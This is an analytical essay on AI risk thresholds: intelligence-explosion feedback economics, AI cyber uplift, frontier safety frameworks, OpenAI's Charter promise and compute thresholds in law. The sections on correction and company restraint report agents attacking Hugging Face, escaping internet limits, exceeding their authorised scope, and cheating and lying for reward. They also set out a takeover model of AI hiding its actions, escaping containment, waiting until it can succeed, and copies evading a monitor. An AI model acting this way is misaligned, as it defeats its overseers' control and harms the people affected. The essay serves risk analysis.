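Recent versions of the argument start from a much narrower ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, starts from AI research alone. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, all giving their own views and not their employers'. Their argument goes roughly like this:

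1. AI becomes able to do AI research as well as the people who do it now, at no greater cost.
2. Companies let it do so and run many copies. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and the copies could add the equivalent of millions more.
3. The extra research produces better AI, which does still more research, and nothing else holds the process back.
4. Years of progress therefore take months or less.
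5. Society can't adapt that quickly to new dangers, people lose oversight of the research, and a company or country with a small lead may gain a decisive one.

The argument relies on two thresholds. AI has to be good enough at research (step 1), and the feedback has to be strong enough to keep speeding itself up (step 3). Good assumes the second threshold is met when he writes "unquestionably".

Neither threshold requires human-level ability in every domain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to take off first, because a computer can quickly check whether a new training method works or a proof is valid. An AI company might then have superb automated researchers while hospitals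 and law firms changed little. Step 5 also requires somebody to use the better training methods to build a system with dangerous abilities. The ability to carry out cyberattacks may be among the easier ones to add, since a computer can also check whether an attack works.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set the threshold higher, at AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour" in general. They think such AI would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. This threshold requires ability across the sciences, but still not in every occupation.

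"Recursive self-improvement" has some of the same problems as "AGI". Cunningham and colleagues write that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, while others use it only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, describes how the phrase suddenly became common on social media after a report from Anthropic. "Intelligence explosion" also has two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities going to infinity in a finite time, while the September paper uses it for years of progress happening in months.

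### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask when progress would keep accelerating even if computing power and human staff stopped growing. They start with *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability.

Suppose efficiency doubles in a year, and each further doubling requires twice as large an improvement as the last. If each doubling makes AI better enough to triple the speed of research, the second doubling takes eight months and the third a little over five. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. But if research becomes only one and a half times as fast after the first doubling, the second takes 16 months and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles the speed of research.

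The general condition is:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and C is AI capability. Each ε is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers the direct effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. Economists have found this term to be well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips, because ideas get harder to find. The second term covers the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

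Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. They also assume that research effort and efficiency grow at about the same rate, as both seem to have done in the past, roughly tripling each year. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 0.065-point gain increases research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

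The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

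They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates. The figure is also for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Dividing the gain by Mythos Preview's score instead would probably give an even smaller gain per point.

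But an average over 16 points can differ from the recent rate. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight made engineers four times as productive, each recent point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey, each recent point would have added about 9%. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that progress was self-reinforcing throughout 2025, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it had become so by the summer of 2026.

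### What the companies' figures show

Figures from the AI companies suggest that automation is advancing quickly. Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be inflated if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution.

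Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding agents for its own staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $50 in April to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model that became Astra. OpenAI probably wouldn't spend this much on agents it found useless, but the chart doesn't show how much faster its research goes.

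The share of research that AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the steps in a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go about 35% faster. To make it go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the steps, and to make it go a hundred times as fast, 99%. This calculation is too simple to be a forecast, because researchers can move to the remaining steps and AI helps with those too. But it shows how automation could grow steadily for years and have most of its effect on speed near the end.

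According to Qubit, progress in some models becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. This doesn't contradict the 9% figure from Cunningham and colleagues, which describes feedback before full automation.

Several things could prevent such a jump:

- **Computing power.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments, not final training runs. A million extra researchers who had to share the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.
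- **Parts AI can't improve.** If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI makes almost free and half from one it can't improve, the total falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind.
- **Data.** Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may really be better training data, which could be slower to collect.
- **The length of each cycle.** It takes time to train a new model and test it before it can help to build the next. In Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't go to infinity in a finite time unless this cycle rapidly shrinks towards zero.
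- **Politics.** Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Ord's result rules out the infinite doublings in the earlier example unless training and testing become almost instant. It doesn't rule out the explosion the September paper describes, since progress can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper acknowledges that diminishing returns, hardware limits and work that resists automation might prevent an explosion.

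Experts were divided before most of this evidence appeared. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some saw a path to rapid acceleration and others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff can see internal results that academics can't, but they work where people expect AI to succeed, so it's hard to say which group's opinion should count for more.

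The most useful new evidence would be fairly mundane information that companies could collect without defining AGI. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The September paper proposes requiring companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the division of spending, and any use of AI in high-stakes research decisions.

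### AI that helps attackers

The argument about misuse has a different threshold:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm, and a lack of skill is one of the main things stopping them.
2. AI becomes able to supply the missing skill.
3. Those people get hold of it, because safeguards fail or because somebody steals or publishes a model.
4. Defences don't improve quickly enough to compensate.
5. Large attacks therefore become more common or more destructive.

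The threshold is in step 2, and it concerns one kind of attack at a time, so a model can reach it without being good at anything else. Step 1 also matters, since expert advice makes little difference to someone whose obstacle is getting the materials. Skilled criminals and government hackers already have the expertise, but AI could let them attack many more targets at once.

AI's abilities can improve gradually while its usefulness to an attacker rises steeply. For example, if an attack has five steps that must all work, an AI that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete the attack about 8% of the time. At 90% for each step, it will complete the attack about 59% of the time. A 50% increase in the success rate at each step therefore makes the whole attack more than seven times as likely to succeed.

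Several AI companies have published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, OpenAI doesn't release it until the risk of severe harm has been sufficiently reduced. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This makes sense if a model could do harm from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

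OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, High, about seven months earlier, in February.

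Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws it found along the way. OpenAI then worked with outside or in-house experts to try Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

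These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes expert-led tests on only one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge that these were representative. It was probably right not to wait for more examples, because wrongly concluding that the model was below the threshold could be very harmful.

Astra's rating doesn't depend on whether it is AGI. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A bank with badly protected software has reason to worry about that ability even if Astra retains nothing it learns from one session to the next.

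### AI that resists correction

The argument about loss of control doesn't need a malicious user. In general terms, it goes like this:

1. Developers train AI by rewarding results, and they can't fully determine which aims it learns.
2. Some systems therefore end up with aims their developers didn't intend.
3. Avoiding correction helps with almost any such aim, because a system that people stop or retrain can't achieve it.
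4. AI becomes able to avoid correction, for example by hiding what it is doing or breaking out of the computers that are meant to contain it.
5. People lose control of it, perhaps permanently.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made a detailed case in a series of lectures. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he supports the first two steps with evidence that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

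He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed much the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, but they concern aims more than abilities, so a company can't rely on a lack of ability to protect it from agents that do have such aims.

The threshold in step 4 depends on people as well as on AI. A model that could easily fool one overworked employee might be unable to evade a good monitoring system. The threshold also depends on how many copies are running. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts to evade it, and agents make 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if no single agent is exceptionally capable.

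Taking over a country would require many more abilities than escaping from a test, which requires only a few, such as hacking and planning. Christiano discusses persuasion, politics, robots and new weapons as well as hacking. Of the three arguments, the one about takeover comes closest to needing superintelligence in its most extreme form. The argument about AI research can support it, since Christiano expects automated research to lead soon to billions of agents that surpass the best people at almost everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, because flaws in how people monitor and shape AI would matter more.

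It is harder to judge whether control would fail suddenly. The abilities may grow gradually, but an AI that expected people to correct it if it acted too soon would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Its behaviour could then change abruptly without any jump in ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about more capable systems, which would be better at judging when to wait.

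The danger could be near even if progress is gradual. Christiano had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually, but in September he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better.

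To test whether its models overstep their limits, OpenAI gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack, along with a tempting way to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on this test, but OpenAI designed it after one incident, and a model that passes it could still misbehave in a situation that looks different.

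### How the frameworks state the thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers much the same ground. The company's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) assess chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Here is how its results compare with OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for Astra:

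| Danger | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (OpenAI) | Critical: can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Reached by Astra |
| Chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | CB-1: abilities relevant to making known weapons | Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached it |
| Chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | CB-2: abilities relevant to novel weapons | Not reached by Opus 5 |
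| Automated AI research (Anthropic) | Can substitute for Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or causes a dramatic acceleration | Not reached by Opus 5, which is "not close" to substituting for staff |
| High-stakes misalignment (Anthropic) | An overall judgement of risk | "Very low" for Opus 5 |

None of these thresholds is defined using the term AGI. The broader term is convenient for describing AI's whole future, as Genewein and colleagues do, but testers need to know which abilities to look for.

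The thresholds are still vague in places. "Dramatic" acceleration could mean twice the usual speed or ten times. Like "bald", the word has no exact cutoff, but Anthropic could fix this by choosing a number. People who disagree about whether Astra has crossed OpenAI's threshold can at least examine the same browser attack.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research combines an ability, doing the work of a research engineer, with an effect, speeding up research. Testers can check for the ability in advance by giving a model that work. They can confirm the effect only after it has happened, which is a problem if the next stage takes weeks. Including both is sensible because AI could speed up research a great deal without being able to replace any one employee completely.

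The two parts may also explain an apparent conflict in Anthropic's reports. In July it said that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, yet by August Claude was leading 26% of its research and development. A model can lead a quarter of the tasks without being able to do anyone's whole job, particularly if the remaining tasks include deciding what to study. Someone watching only for full substitution would have missed most of that change.

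The misalignment result is the least like a threshold. Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model whose risk it had already rated very low. The comparison is valid only if the earlier rating was right. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it reported greater uncertainty because of companies' disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

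## Does abandoning the term hide those thresholds?

A company could stop saying "AGI" without changing any of these thresholds. But few people outside the field read safety frameworks. Most hear about AI's dangers from executives and campaigners, and one of the industry's best-known promises depends on the term.

### What gradual language leaves out

When Altman dismissed the term "AGI" on CNBC, he pointed instead to the "continuing exponential of model capability". Capability may rise smoothly, but that doesn't determine when a company has to warn the government or stop training.

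The principles Altman wrote for OpenAI in April 2026 have the same gap. He expected "periods" when the company would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He didn't say what would start such a period, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had missed one.

A public warning also needs a short name. Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories could call for a ban on superintelligence in one sentence. They would probably have found it harder to rally people against "models that can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems", even though that phrase describes a danger more precisely. A company that drops the name without offering another invites Tegmark's suspicion that it is trying to avoid regulation.

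Gradual progress can still be described with distinct thresholds, though. A river rises smoothly, but a town can decide to close the low road when the water reaches three metres and evacuate the hospital when it reaches five. The town chose those heights because of where the road and the hospital are, not because the water changes at them. A plan to act only when there was "a flood" would serve the town badly, and a plan only to note that the water was rising would be worse.

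### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This would typically happen once the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions.

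The promise used to have some force. Under OpenAI's earlier company agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. In 2023, OpenAI cited the promise as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. But the restructuring plan of December 2024 didn't mention it, according to the statement from Not For Private Gain, which had criticised the plan.

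Two state attorneys general then brought the Charter back. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new for-profit company to publish it. Delaware News (2025) announced that Delaware's attorney general had secured a commitment that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. A lawyer in her office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but pointed out that the Charter's promise to step aside isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

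It is unclear whether OpenAI still means to keep the promise. Altman's principles of April 2026 leave it out, give less prominence to AGI, and replace a fairly specific duty with talk of "periods". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Also that April, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". Yet the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August, with the promise unchanged.

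Nobody appears to have invoked the promise since Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which depends on a definition of AGI. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

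The promise would be hard to invoke, because it applies only if another project comes close to AGI "before we do". If Brockman is right that Astra is AGI, OpenAI got there first and the promise no longer applies. A company can therefore escape this duty by announcing that it has built AGI.

If Brockman is wrong, somebody has to estimate a rival's chances. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since Amodei thinks powerful AI could be a year or two away. But OpenAI may be just as close, and the Charter doesn't cover a tie. The relevant evidence is also incomplete. GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, is the OpenAI test closest to the Charter's definition of AGI. But OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score for Astra at the launch, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

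The Charter also requires the other project to be "safety-conscious". Asked on 18 November about Anthropic's safety practices, Altman replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A clearer term than "AGI" wouldn't help anyone judge whether a project meets that requirement. The Charter also doesn't say who decides. If the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, made the decision, nine of its eleven board members would also be members of the company's own board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

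Stepping aside might even be illegal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking the main American antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A deal to stop competing with Anthropic would seem open to a similar complaint.

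The vagueness of "AGI" is thus only one of several reasons the promise is hard to use, but OpenAI could fix that one. If it replaced "AGI" with "an automated AI researcher", its target for March 2028, the trigger would be something OpenAI already tries to measure.

OpenAI has already given up another commitment that depended on the term. Its non-profit was once supposed to govern any AGI the company built, but Not For Private Gain reports that the non-profit lost this right in the restructuring. It instead has a safety committee that can halt a release even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds. The committee can act without deciding what counts as AGI, but no trigger requires it to act.

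### When "not AGI" sounds like "safe"

The term "AGI" can hide thresholds too. Astra's launch set off a long argument over whether the model was AGI, and ARC Prize's co-founder reasonably said that the evidence wasn't sufficient. Someone who heard only that could have concluded that nothing very important had happened. But Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, where OpenAI's previous leading model for such work, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 5.5%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that these cybersecurity results are narrow by design. They are therefore little evidence of whether Astra is AGI, and vice versa.

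This is likely to happen again, because most definitions of AGI require many abilities at once. Suppose a definition requires ten abilities, one of which is dangerous, and they arrive in random order. There is a nine in ten chance that the dangerous one arrives before the set is complete, while people can still truthfully say "this isn't AGI yet". The order isn't really random, and a dangerous ability such as hacking may well come early, which would make the problem worse.

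An early announcement of AGI can be just as misleading. People who had learned to treat AGI as the point of danger, and then heard Altman say it "kinda went whooshing by", might conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

### Putting other words into the same argument

One way to test whether a term hides a threshold is to take an argument about risk, replace the ability it starts from with that term, and see whether the conclusion is still as well supported. The argument about automated research, for example, starts from AI that can do all AI research at least as well as people, and concludes that many copies of it could produce new models faster than anyone can check them.

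Whether an AGI could do AI research depends on the definition of "AGI". Google DeepMind's researchers suggested that AGI must at least match the median adult, but neither the median adult nor a million copies of one could do AI research. Under the Charter's definition, AI has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI research is a tiny share of that work, so a system could qualify and still be no use to AI researchers. Hassabis's definition supports the argument, because a system with all the capabilities of the human mind could do AI research.

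The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is a borderline case. It would include AI research, but only 90% of its tasks. If people did the rest at their old pace, research could speed up only about tenfold. That might still overwhelm the people checking the results, but it's a weaker premise than the original.

"Powerful AI" shows the thresholds better, because Amodei's list includes the ability to do very difficult work in programming, mathematics and engineering. It also specifies millions of copies of the AI, which the argument needs too. One gap remains, since the list requires the AI to be brilliant only in "most" relevant fields.

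"Automated AI researcher" would be a perfect substitute if it meant a system that did every part of the job, but OpenAI's version works under human supervision. If people still choose which projects to pursue and check each result before the next project starts, they limit how fast the research can go. The argument holds if they stop doing so, but then OpenAI's definition no longer describes the system.

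The argument fails for a measure like "AI doing profitable work", the sort Huang offered analysts in August, because programs that book holidays and answer customers' complaints could earn billions without helping to train a model.

People also use these terms in reverse, to argue that there is no danger yet, so the table includes a second test:

| Term | If such AI exists, does the argument still work? | If no such AI exists, can people rule out this danger? |
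|---|---|---|
| AGI | Only under demanding definitions, such as Hassabis's | No, a system that was good only at AI research could come first |
| Powerful AI | Nearly | No, for the same reason |
| Automated AI researcher | Yes, if it does the whole job without waiting for people | Not entirely, because partial automation could overwhelm weak oversight |
| AI doing profitable work | No | No, a company could use AI researchers for years before selling what they produced |

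None of the terms passes the second test. Even "AI that can do all AI research" fails it, because a company that supervised its AI carelessly could lose track of research that AI had only half taken over. People can use a threshold to decide when to take more precautions, but they should not treat everything below it as safe.

### Why companies held back in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own work several times in 2026. It's worth comparing the reported reasons, because they show what actually makes a company stop.

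| When | What OpenAI did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| August | Stopped parts of its training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September | Limited Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users | It confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level |
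| September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents had got around limits on their internet access and entered government websites without permission |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised concerns about the model |

OpenAI restricted Astra in August because of a finding about hacking and the wording of its own framework. Reuters reported the restrictions on 7 August, before OpenAI had confirmed Astra's level. The framework's phrase "cannot rule out" sets a much lower standard of proof than the Charter's "better-than-even chance", so OpenAI acted on less certainty about a narrow danger than it had promised to require for AGI.

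Behaviour, rather than a new level of ability, prompted the September pause. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, one agent on a search task exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Webtekno adds that when OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence in November, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. Anthropic, by contrast, said that no safety incident had prompted its decision to delay the first stage of training for new models by six weeks.

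The reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is less certain. An Associated Press report carried by CityNews, *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), refers only to concerns from OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That would again be a finding about conduct. A model can overstep its instructions without being especially capable, though a more capable one can do more harm.

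None of these reports gives the arrival of AGI as a reason, which is good evidence that companies can restrain themselves without the term. The reports also show a weakness in relying on capability thresholds alone, because agents' behaviour prompted several of the decisions and OpenAI discovered some of it only after the agents had got out.

Narrow triggers also restrain only part of what a company does. The day after OpenAI said it was withholding its more advanced model, Altman introduced a set of always-on agents called Dots, and the company released an upgraded model called GPT-6.1 Sol. The Charter's promise would have required the whole company to stop competing and start assisting. Nobody has attached such a broad duty to a cybersecurity rating, so people who want one have to write it into the new thresholds.

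OpenAI's newer language doesn't yet specify a threshold. Jakub Pachocki said at Astra's launch that the company wouldn't accept a decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a certain level", and that it had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling. It makes sense to track that ability, but outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached the level until somebody states it.

### What triggers duties in law

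Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining AGI by counting the operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or effects are comparable. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on large developers, who have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

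A company can calculate these numbers before it starts training, and nobody has to decide whether the result will be intelligent. But the numbers become a less reliable guide to ability over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they have in the past, then after a little over two years a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations. The newer model would be just as dangerous but fall below New York's threshold. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly fixes this, because it lets officials consider what a model can do.

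The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. "Matches or exceeds people across most domains" is close to what most people mean by AGI, so the bill uses the grander term for the lower level of ability. As introduced, the bill requires systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be submitted for government testing, whether or not they meet that definition. Superintelligence is one of the things the testing programme is supposed to watch for.

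Under that arrangement, officials can check the number of operations without an argument, and legislators and voters can learn from the definition of superintelligence why the tests exist. Bonta's lawsuit doesn't depend on the count or the definition, because a court can decide whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate whatever the model is called. But such lawsuits usually come after something has already gone wrong.
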